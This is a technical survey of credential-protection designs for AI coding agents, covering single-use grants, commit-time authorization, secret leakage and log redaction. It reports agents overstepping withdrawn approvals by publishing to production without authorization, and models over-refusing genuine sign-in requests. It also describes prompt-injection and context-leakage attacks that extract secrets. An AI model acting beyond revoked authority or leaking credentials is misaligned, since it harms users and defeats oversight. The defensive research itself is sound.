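H(fixed label, random value, H(operation))
```

If a script changes the branch name after the user signs, the custodian computes a different hash and the signature check fails. If the script submits the same grant again, the custodian rejects it because it has already marked the random value as used. The passkey also produces the key that decrypts the stored credential, so a thief who copies the custodian's disk can't read the credential without the user's device.

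Yu and colleagues define seven security properties for systems of this kind:

| Property | What it requires | Does SUDP meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to an approval by the user | Yes |
| Operation binding | Approval of one operation can't cause a different one | Yes |
| Use boundedness | Operations stay within the approved limits | Yes |
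| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An attacker who controls the agent can't get the credential | Yes |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | An attacker who copies the custodian's stored data can't get it | Yes |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | An attacker who reads the custodian's memory can't get it | No, this needs protected hardware |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period gives no access in another | Yes, if the outside service cancels old credentials |

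The SUDP paper proves the six positive results by hand under standard cryptographic assumptions and leaves machine-checked analysis to later work. SUDP lacks the remaining property because the custodian has to hold the credential in memory while using it. ChainDrop took secrets from the memory of a build runner, so the custodian should at least run on a different machine from the sandbox.

The paper also rates four existing systems that manage secrets for agents. Two of them, Aegis and IronClaw, withhold the credential from a compromised agent. Anthropic's proxy design for its Agent SDK does so only in part, and an arrangement based on HashiCorp's Vault doesn't. None of the four provides operation binding or use boundedness, because none requires the user to authorize a specific operation. The git proxy for Claude Code on the web, which the paper doesn't rate, doesn't limit the agent to one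 operation either. It restricts the agent to one branch, but the agent can push any commit there any number of times.

Yu and colleagues wrote the definitions, applied them strictly and relied on public documentation. They add that a failed rating describes what a system is designed to do, not its quality. A broker that enforces a narrow rule may well be enough for a low-risk task.

The cryptography adds little time. In the researchers' test on one machine, an authorized call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, 0.76 milliseconds more than a direct call with a bearer token. They used software to imitate the passkey, so the figure excludes the time a person needs to read the request and respond.

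The guarantee also depends on the broker describing the operation completely. If the description left out the request body, where git puts the branch and the commit, a script could replace both after approval. The user's device must display every relevant detail, and the custodian must encode the description exactly as the device does. If two different operations had the same encoding, approval of one would also work for the other.

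### Why two single-use tokens can mean two pushes

Suppose the broker pushes the commit and GitHub creates the branch, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the push worked, so it requests the push again. The issuer treats this as a new request and issues another single-use token. One approval has now led to two pushes, even though each token was used only once.

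Repeating a git push often does nothing, because the branch already contains the commit. But if a colleague deleted the branch between the two pushes, the second would restore it. Repeating other operations can do more harm. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 twice after losing the reply to the first request, which the paper calls semantic replay.

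Their system, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of each token. It identifies an approval as follows:

```
action        = (user, operation, arguments, target)
authorization = (action, confirmation, budget)
```

For the push, the target is the repository, and the arguments include the branch and the commit. The confirmation is the specific occasion when the developer said yes, and the budget is the number of times the developer allowed the action, here one. The identity doesn't include the token's number, the agent's session or the program making the request. CapLease can restrict an approval to one session or program, but a new session doesn't create a new approval.

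CapLease keeps a permanent record of each authorization, and each permitted use passes through three states:

- **Issued.** The approval is available. If the agent asks again for the same action under the same confirmation, CapLease returns the existing record.
- **Prepared.** A program has claimed the use and is about to contact the outside service. The database lets only one program make this change, even if several try at once. CapLease also creates a fixed identifier for the operation, which it sends with the request.
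- **Committed.** The service has returned a receipt with the same identifier, and CapLease has recorded that the operation is complete.

These rules give a chain of limits:

**effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ budget**

Issues are the uses that CapLease makes available, admissions are the uses that programs claim, and effects are the changes that happen at the outside service. CapLease can enforce the limits on issues and admissions by itself because both depend only on its own database.

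The limit on effects needs help from the outside service because CapLease and GitHub keep separate databases that can't be updated in a single step. If CapLease crashes after sending the push, the push is still marked "prepared" in its record, whether or not GitHub created the branch. CapLease might then leave the push undone if it gives up, or do it twice if it tries again. The safe solution is to repeat the request with the same identifier and have the service recognise it and return the earlier result. When Xu and colleagues tested a service that acted on repeated requests, some effects happened twice.

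Many services don't offer this. *AID-Guard* (2026), a similar design, forbids automatic retries in such cases and counts the uncertain attempt against the budget. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) requires the caller to look up the original operation by its identifier instead of submitting an equivalent new one. For the push, a broker could first check on GitHub which commit the branch contains. If it finds the approved commit, the push worked. If it finds no branch, the push may have failed or someone may have deleted the branch, so the broker should ask the developer.

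Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a high-risk action when its outcome is uncertain. They gave models from three families 282 such actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran every combination three times. In 4,036 of the 10,152 runs (39.8%), the agent proposed an equivalent action again without any attacker involved. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a handover to another agent or a restart. An issuer that tracked only token numbers rejected used tokens but issued a new one for every repeated request.

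CapLease and a comparison system called Server Ledger both prevented all of these repeated effects when the receiving service ignored duplicates. Server Ledger keeps the same records as CapLease but gives the agent's program only a reference to them, so the protection comes from the permanent record and doesn't depend on the form of the token. An existing broker could add such a record without adopting a new kind of token.

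In the same tests, SUDP rejected repeated use of a grant but allowed a fresh grant for the same approval every time. The tests somewhat understate SUDP's protection, because the user has to sign each grant and so would see a second request and could refuse it. That safeguard doesn't help if software signs automatically, or if the user assumes that the second request is an ordinary retry.

Two other designs show that whether a single-use limit stops a repeated action depends on what the system counts. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) ties each single-use permit to the underlying operation, so a new grant or retry number doesn't authorize that operation again. *KedgeFlow* (2026) proves that one authorization record can't permit two uses. It doesn't detect two records for the same action, so it relies on the trusted software that creates the records to avoid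 duplicates.

### Checking the approval when the push happens

A developer may approve a push and then change their mind, or the situation may change while the agent is still working. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, where "commit" means the moment a change takes effect. At that moment, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact change. It can have five parts:

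| Part | What it could mean for the push |
|---|---|
| Grant | The developer's approval is still in force |
| Premises | The main branch hasn't changed since the tests passed |
| Dependencies | The required test run has finished |
| Binding | The request names the approved repository, branch and commit |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and can also require the other parts where they matter. If one justification has lapsed, another complete one, such as a second developer's approval of the same push, is enough.

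All the parts must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro explains why with a support ticket, but the same problem could occur with the push. Suppose the developer approves the push while the main branch is at version 7, then approves it again for version 8 when the branch moves on. The developer then spots a problem and withdraws the newer approval, but forgets the older one.

A system that checks each part separately would find a live approval for version 7 and a statement, left over from the withdrawn approval, that correctly names version 8. Both are genuine and current, but no live approval covers the push at version 8. Commit-time authorization prevents this mismatch by requiring every statement to include the identifier of its own justification. Computer-checked proofs show that the rule works if the services issuing the statements are honest and never reuse identifiers.

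Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, sits in front of the service that makes the change and selects a complete justification. The service then checks that justification again in the same indivisible step as the change. Without this second check, the push would still go through if the developer withdrew the approval after CommitGate had accepted it.

Limiting a credential to one operation is harder when one system holds the approvals and another holds the repository. The approval system issues a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact change, and the repository uses it up when it makes the change. The reservation remains valid even if the developer withdraws the approval. If the reservation lasts ten seconds and the developer withdraws approval after one second, the agent can still push the change during the remaining nine. A shorter reservation reduces this risk but is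 more likely to expire before a slow request arrives.

### Approvals that covered the wrong action

Real products have had both problems: approvals that covered the wrong action and approvals that remained valid after the facts behind them changed. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product's action didn't match the approval even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. For example, Claude Code could install a plugin from a branch whose name matched the approved commit's identifier. In another case, Cursor's approval window hid some of a command's arguments.

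In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw, for instance, could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. If the approval had included a hash of the script, OpenClaw could have detected the change by comparing the hash when it ran the script.

Describing the approved action exactly seems the more urgent improvement, since it addresses the larger group of advisories. The advisories don't show how common either problem is, because 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro chose only those that fit the definition. None involved mixing two justifications, which appears only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed.

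Santos-Grueiro also tested the design on two tasks close to the running example. In each, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had to fix an old bug in the Python library Requests, run the tests, create a commit and publish it to a production repository. The release instructions were to publish to a separately approved staging repository if the agent lost approval for production.

In some runs, the release service withdrew production approval without notifying the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed four such runs with only an ordinary check that the repository hadn't changed. All 12 runs ended with an unauthorized release to production. The code passed its tests every time, so measuring only task success would have missed the problem.

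With CommitGate and the final check, none of 12 similar runs published to production, because the release service refused any push without a current approval. In 11 of the runs, the agents read the refusal and published to staging as instructed, and in the other they stopped. When nobody withdrew approval, all 12 protected runs published to production normally.

Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, published in only 2 of 32 runs across all conditions, mostly because they failed to finish the task. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how weaker agents respond to a refusal.

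Telling the agent that conditions have changed helps, but the service can't rely on it. In a separate set of tasks without the final check, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change and completed the task in 25 of 36 runs when nobody told it that conditions had changed, and in one run when it was told. A developer can also withdraw approval after the agent has read its last message, and then only the service can block the agent's action.

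CommitGate's initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler authorizer applying the same policy. The whole process, including the reservation, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, so the difference would be hard to notice.

Adoption will probably be harder than these delays suggest. Santos-Grueiro controlled the release service and the git repository, and could check the approval in the same transaction that updated the branch. A project that uses a hosted code service usually can't add its own check to that transaction. Its broker could check the approval immediately before forwarding the push, but would miss a withdrawal in the brief gap between the check and the branch update.

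### What each design leaves open

The table compares how the three designs would handle the push.

| Event | SUDP | CapLease | Commit-time authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script changes the branch after approval | Refuses the push | Refuses the push | Refuses the push |
| The reply is lost and the agent asks again | Requires another signature | Returns to the existing record | Refuses only if the policy makes the approval single-use or the first push made it outdated |
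| The developer withdraws approval | An unused grant normally lasts until it expires | Refuses if the withdrawal comes before the "prepared" state | Refuses, unless a reservation is still valid |
| The main branch changes after approval | Doesn't notice unless the operation includes this condition | Doesn't notice unless an earlier check includes it | Refuses if the policy includes this condition |
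| A script searches the sandbox for the credential | Finds only a reference | Depends on a separate broker | Depends on a separate broker |

SUDP places its trust in the custodian and the user's device. If attackers take over the device's passkey, they can approve operations themselves.

CapLease needs a database that never loses or reverses its records, and software that can tell when two differently worded requests mean the same thing. When Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of equivalent requests, rules written for each tool cut the share wrongly treated as separate actions from 13.9% to 0.9%. CapLease also depends on an earlier check to decide whether an action is acceptable. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled tools that make changes as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

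Commit-time authorization relies on whoever writes the policy to list every fact that matters. If the policy doesn't mention the main branch, a change there won't stop the push. A policy that lists too much will block legitimate work when something harmless changes. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a counter covering a whole service caused the system to refuse all nine harmless cases, while narrower conditions let all nine through.

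A broker could combine these designs by requiring a signature for the exact push, keeping a permanent record of the signature's use and checking the approval again just before pushing. None of the three papers tests this combination. The broker would still carry out a harmful push if the developer approved it.

### Can anyone approve every operation?

One objection is that people won't read a constant stream of exact descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

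The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated reviewer. But the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful and clicking through familiar prompts.

More exact prompts help somewhat. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's stated rules.

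| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant history joined together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

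Restricting an operation to exact arguments wasn't enough because an earlier step could cause the harm. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor, but a planted instruction makes it copy the raw invoices into the file. The file name and recipient still look fine. A push can have the same problem if the agent copied confidential data into the commit, since nobody can tell from the branch and hash where the data came from.

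Joining the history together seems promising, but the study was too small to establish that it works better than a full log. After adjustment, the rate of forbidden approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the joined history, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reading the history also took about twice as long as reading a short description, so it is impractical for every command.

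Supporters of one-operation credentials can reply that a person doesn't have to issue every grant. SUDP lets a user sign a list of operations at once, or a standing grant for repeated use until a set time. Yu and colleagues expect calls to the model provider to use standing grants, because the agent makes those calls at every step. Santos-Grueiro's design also accepts a standing rule, as long as the approval system derives a separate grant for each exact action. For example, a developer could allow up to three pushes to the task's branch before 15:00, and the broker would issue a separate grant for each push.

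This solves the volume problem but gives up some protection. A hijacked agent could obtain a grant for any commit that the rule allows, including one with malicious code, because nobody judges the individual commit. The authority then resembles that of an ordinary scoped token behind a broker, although the grants also limit the number of pushes, record each one and protect against changes after approval.

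Standing rules also fail if they omit important details. Four of the 17 advisories concerned reusable approvals that recorded, for example, a command without its arguments or a file transfer without its destination machine. The fixes made these approvals more specific.

Writing good rules may be hard for users too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action. The share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among the rule-writers than among those who decided on each action.

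Participants approved most of that overreach case by case. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. "Allow" rules let through the other 15. The study is therefore better evidence about people's reluctance to decide in advance than about policies that settle the question. A software team can also write much more specific rules about repositories and branches than Yan's participants could about categories such as "send or publish information".

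An automated reviewer could also issue the credentials. In the experiment with testers, Anthropic's reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely control. A fixed policy would give the developer more control, and a reviewer could examine the requests that the policy permits.

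In the running example, a policy could reasonably issue the grants for downloading the private package, pushing to the task's branch and opening the pull request. A colleague will review the code before anyone merges it. If the agent asks to publish a new version of the company's package, a person should approve that exact release after seeing the changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

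## What happens when a secret enters the model's context?

A credential broker keeps real tokens out of the sandbox, but many developers still leave tokens where an agent's commands can read them. Suppose the private package in the running example fails to download, and the agent prints npm's settings to find out why. The settings include the registry token, which is now in the model's context.

### Where the copies go

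If the token appears at step 5 of a 40-step task, the next 35 requests to the model contain it, unless the agent's program drops the old output. Other software also copies the token.

| Copy | How the token gets there | Who may be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The program adds the command's output to the context | Anyone who can steer the agent during the session |
| Later model requests | The program resends the context | The model provider and any gateway on the route |
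| Provider's records | The provider may store requests for a time | Provider staff, or an intruder |
| Session file | The program saves the conversation so that the developer can resume it | Any program running under the developer's account |
| Trace | A monitoring tool records each model request and tool call | Everyone with access to the monitoring tool |
| Summary | The model condenses a long conversation and may repeat the token | The same people, even after the program drops the original output |
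| Memory | The agent saves notes for later tasks | Anyone who can steer a later session |
| Generated code | The model writes the token into a script or test | Everyone who can read the repository |

The developer controls only some of these copies and may not know about all of them, so revoking the token is more reliable than trying to delete every copy.

A secret can also enter the context without a command printing it. Sonar's *Your Secrets Are Leaking to AI Coding Agents* describes developers who paste a failing request, including its key, into the chat to ask what went wrong. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in the instruction files that agents read at the start of every session, including in notes on fixing an "API key invalid" error. Such a key enters the context each time, even if the task is unrelated to it.

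Some coding agents send out more than the model's context. Sonar describes a researcher who found xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploading whole repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had planted a test key and a database password in a settings file, and both appeared unaltered in the traffic.

### Programs that print their own credentials

The best evidence on how often program output exposes credentials comes from agent skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions for the model with scripts for the agent to run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace.

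The researchers first searched the skills' instructions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container containing fake credentials, and recorded its network traffic, file changes and output. Every fake credential carried a marker unique to the skill, so they could tell which skill had leaked it. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task whose material contained a prompt injection.

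These runs flagged 1,427 skills. Three of the researchers reviewed them all and judged 907 harmless because each had a declared and necessary reason to send the credential. They classed 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and 83 as malicious. These 520 affected skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contain 1,708 issues, 1,371 of them in the vulnerable skills.

| Cause in the careless skills | Issues | Share | Skills affected |
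|---|---|---|---|
| The script prints a credential | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| The skill's files contain a credential | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| The script passes a credential in command arguments or a web address | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| A credential remains in a history, cache or temporary file | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

Programmers often print values while debugging and forget to remove the print statement. In an ordinary program, the value appears on the programmer's screen, but in a skill it also enters the model's context. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token after login. The researchers confirmed in the sandbox that a prompt injection could then extract them.

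The researchers count a credential as leaked once it reaches any channel the skill doesn't need, including the model's context. Most of the 1,007 printing issues are therefore exposures an attacker could use, but the study doesn't establish that anyone did.

The claim that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution also needs care, because only 283 leaked in at least two of their three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run, and otherwise only when the material contained a prompt injection.

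The true share of affected skills could be higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis fully covered only Python and JavaScript and could miss a credential that a script first copied into another variable. The sample also came from a single marketplace, SkillsMP, and all the tests used Claude Code with its default settings.

Coding agents may also have introduced some of the leaks. In 72% of cases where a skill's files contained a credential, the project's commit messages mentioned an AI tool such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues conclude that these tools spread insecure habits. But they don't report how many unaffected skills had similar messages, so the figure could simply reflect how many people now write skills with AI.

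After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the files. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository that keep a secret even after the original developer deletes it.

### Approvals that saved the password

The model can also copy a secret from its context into a command. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, gives the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to look something up in a test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the database password from the project's configuration. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the full command, including the password, in a settings file in the project's folder.

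The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for these files from November 1 to 3, 2026. It found 104,185 public copies, of which 1,122 contained a total of 1,379 secrets, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 secrets in older versions of the files, shared team settings and saved agent conversations. In total, Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public repositories.

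Database passwords were the most common kind of secret in the current files, with 379 cases. Apiiro also found 43 logins for public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab or npm, and 23 Amazon keys. It counted a value as a secret if it matched a provider's key format or appeared next to the address of a public server. It didn't try any of them, so some may have expired or never worked. One organization that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key was live. Apiiro sells security products and benefits if the problem looks serious, but it is open about what it didn't test.

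About one file in 93 contained a secret, and the risk grows as a developer approves more commands. Cornelißen reports finding secrets in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

When Claude Code first creates the file in a git repository, it tries to keep the file private by adding it to that computer's list of files for git to ignore. The list isn't copied with the project folder, so it doesn't protect the file on another machine, and git doesn't apply it to files it already tracks. The security company Lakera warns in *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* that published npm packages can also include the file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* reported in April 2026 that Lakera had scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them, 30 of which contained live credentials.

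Apiiro saw the same behaviour with the newer models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, because Claude Code saves the commands whichever model it runs. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved full commands to a project file by default.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from these files and that the company was considering ways to prevent the problem. He also said that people had created and committed the public copies by hand. But in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, commits that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the file, though a developer may have told the agent to commit everything.

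Half of the files with secrets had been public for more than 217 days. A one-hour token would have expired long before then, and a saved command that contained a broker's placeholder would not have exposed the secret. The same secrets also appeared in 211 forks of 74 repositories.

When Apiiro ran two popular automatic scanners on the 1,122 files with secrets, gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Scanners look mainly for known key formats, so they can miss a password inside a command, which can look like any other word. Software that tries to remove secrets from tool results before the model reads them has the same difficulty.

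### Can the model decide who should get a secret?

If a secret has to be in the context, the developer might tell the model to be careful with it. The model then has to judge each time whether a destination should receive the secret.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) tested this on seven models using phishing, in which an attacker imitates a real service to collect logins. The tasks involve email and websites rather than software projects, but a coding agent with a token in its context could encounter a fake login page or registry in much the same way. All the services and passwords were fictional, and the researchers recorded what the agent submitted.

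In one setting, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In the other, the agent had the user's account details while it sorted an inbox, and nobody asked it to sign in anywhere. Each phishing case had a genuine counterpart, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

| Model | Leaked when asked to sign in | Genuine sign-ins not completed | Leaked while sorting the inbox | Genuine inbox requests not completed |
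|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, the small and older Llama-3.1-8B, leaked in 76.7% of the phishing cases when the user asked it to sign in. Leak rates in the inbox setting were low partly because the models often did not act on requests, including about half or more of the genuine ones.

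Cautiously worded requests made this worse. When sorting an inbox for a cautious user, the five commercial models leaked in at most 3.1% of phishing cases but completed at most 4.2% of genuine requests.

More specific help worked better. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the official domain and told it to compare that with the link, its leak rate in the sign-in setting fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more genuine sign-ins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. But the models tended to compare only the domain names and overlook whether the connection was encrypted. Averaged over the two settings, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 51.6% of the cases with the right domain but an unencrypted connection. Counting any password sent in these cases as a leak is strict, because the password goes to the right server and is exposed only if someone intercepts it.

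A credential broker makes the same comparison in code. That code can have bugs, as Docker's did, but an urgent email can't make it grant an exception. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, still disclosed the login in more than a fifth of cases after the researchers had told it the right answer.

### Secrets that show in unrelated answers

A model may also reveal something about a secret without writing it. Each word the model writes depends on everything in its context, so a secret can slightly change its answers to unrelated questions. Someone who has studied the same model closely may be able to infer something about the secret from those answers.

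In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked them for harmless, unrelated output and trained a second model to guess the number from that output.

| Length of the secret | Best result | Expected from guessing |
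|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 100% of numbers fully correct (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% of numbers fully correct (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits correct (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 10% |

These are the highest leak rates across many combinations of questions and guessing methods, and the 82% comes from a test on about 100 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest rate at four digits, leaking 44% of its numbers. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano never leaked more than expected from guessing at four digits or longer.

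The researchers think the leak occurs because a model told to protect a number tends to avoid it elsewhere, which leaves a detectable gap. The models that avoided their number most also leaked most. If this explanation is right, the instruction to keep the secret helps cause the leak. On Claude Opus 4.6, when the instruction was one short line, the attack got 5.4% of digits right, which is worse than guessing. When the instruction was a long confidentiality policy, it got 64.3% right.

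Models whose weights anyone can download have a similar weakness. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a four-digit PIN in its context, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked it for lists of random numbers. They threw out every list that contained the PIN or anything close to it. They recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly (48%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 61%), using about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN. This attack requires the model's weights and a close approximation of the prompt. In much smaller tests, the method recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B.

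Stricter instructions helped with Qwen3-8B but not with Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker had to choose among five options, four known PINs or no PIN, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Instruction to the model | Attacker chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Don't reveal the password | 79.2% |
| Don't let the password affect the numbers | 60.0% |
| Act as if there were no password | 50.4% |
| A warning that someone will check for leaks | 44.0% |

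The two studies differ on whether more emphatic wording helps, perhaps because their models are so different, but no instruction reliably stopped the leak in either study.

For coding agents, the danger from this kind of inference is still mostly theoretical. Both studies used short numbers, and accuracy fell quickly with length, from a best rate of 89% for individual digits in four-digit numbers to 41% in eight-digit ones. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, while a random key of 40 letters and digits has more than 10<sup>71</sup>, so an attacker who learns a few characters still can't use it. Bhardwaj and colleagues list keys with letters as future work. Fairoze and colleagues' attack also requires that the attacker know the secret's length and that the instructions single out the secret as something to protect.

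The paper's last experiment is more worrying for an agent that reads strangers' files. The attacker could also use prompt injection to make the model encode the secret in innocent-looking output. The secret was a nine-digit US Social Security number held by a realistic personal assistant. The attacker recovered all nine digits in about 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model gave up the number when asked directly. An API key is much longer than nine digits, but length is a weaker protection when the attacker can give the model instructions. A filter that searches the output for the secret would also find nothing to remove.

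Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of any context that produces output for others to see. In the running example, a broker would keep the registry token out of such a context, because npm's settings would contain only a placeholder.

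## How can tool results and logs be redacted without breaking the agent's work?

In the running example, the agent printed npm's settings to find out why a download had failed, and the output included the registry token, which the agent didn't need. A program between the agent's tools and the model can pass on the reason for the failure and withhold the token in two ways. It can redact the raw output by removing or replacing secret values, usually by searching for patterns such as known key formats. Or it can discard the raw output and return a structured tool result, which is a fixed set of named fields.

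### The failed download as four fields

Suppose the agent repeats the download with detailed output switched on, and the tool prints the whole exchange with the registry:

```
GET /@acme/billing
Host: npm.acme.example
Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-TOKEN

401 Unauthorized
X-Request-Id: 7f3c91
{"message": "Access denied for EXAMPLE-TOKEN"}
```

A tool that returns named fields would give the model only this:

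```
status:       401
error class:  authentication_failed
resource:     @acme/billing
request id:   7f3c91
```

The status and error class are enough for the agent to stop searching the settings and ask for a working credential. Registry staff can use the request identifier to find the request in their records. The tool never copies the header or the message, so a token in any format stays out of the context.

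A structured result that includes only listed fields fails more safely than pattern matching, which removes only what it recognises. If the list omits a field the agent needs, the gap soon becomes obvious, whereas a missing pattern exposes a secret and probably nobody notices.

Structured results work well for requests with a few possible outcomes, but much less well for test suites. To fix a failing test, the agent needs the error message, the lines of code involved and the values that differed, and nobody can list all of that in advance. A project will probably need named fields for tools that handle credentials and pattern matching for build and test output.

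### Fields that can still contain a secret

If the tool in the example had also returned the registry's message, it would have returned the token. Any field that holds free text can leak a credential in the same way, and so can a web address, because some services accept a key in the address.

*Semantic conventions for HTTP spans*, part of the open OpenTelemetry standard for recording what programs do, prohibits usernames and passwords in recorded addresses. It also recommends masking the values of certain query parameters that often carry secrets. Developers can supply their own list of parameters, but it replaces the default list, so a developer who wants to mask one more parameter could unmask all the others. Recording a template such as `/users/{id}` is safer because it shows the form of the address without its values.

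The tool should choose the error class from a short, predefined list. It should also limit the length and permitted characters of the request identifier, because the registry supplies it and a malicious registry could put a prompt injection there. These limits would block most such injections. If the agent needs a free-text explanation, the tool can search that one field for secrets, and the agent's program should treat the text as untrusted.

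### What pattern matching misses

GitHub Actions masks secrets in its logs, and GitHub documents where this fails. According to an earlier GitHub guide, the runner searches the log for exact matches of any value stored as a GitHub secret and for common encodings of it, such as Base64. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists 14 other kinds of sensitive data that GitHub masks even when they aren't stored as secrets. They include npm tokens, database connection strings and headers with bearer tokens, so this masking should catch the header in the example.

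But GitHub doesn't guarantee that every secret will be redacted, because programs can transform a secret in many ways before printing it. Base64, for instance, encodes three bytes at a time, so a token's encoded form depends on where it starts in the surrounding text. A filter that searches only for the token encoded by itself can miss it when it's encoded together with a username. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* acknowledges the same problem in another build system, which also misses secrets when the shell adds escape characters to them.

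Masking can also fail when a program prints only part of a stored secret. If a project stores several passwords as one block of JSON, GitHub's filter searches for the whole block. Datadog warns that the filter doesn't recognise a single field printed on its own. GitHub recommends storing each value separately.

The third gap is secrets that the masking doesn't recognize. GitHub's list has no entry for Amazon's access keys or for OpenAI's and Anthropic's API keys. The runner also recognizes only the stored secrets that the current job uses. GitHub tells developers to register any other sensitive value themselves, including temporary cloud credentials that a job obtains while it runs. Moving to short-lived credentials can therefore create new gaps in the masking.

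These gaps matter most for accidental leaks. CloudBees calls masking a secondary, best-effort defence and warns that malicious authors can easily bypass it or steal secrets without using the log.

### Substitutes that keep the form of the original

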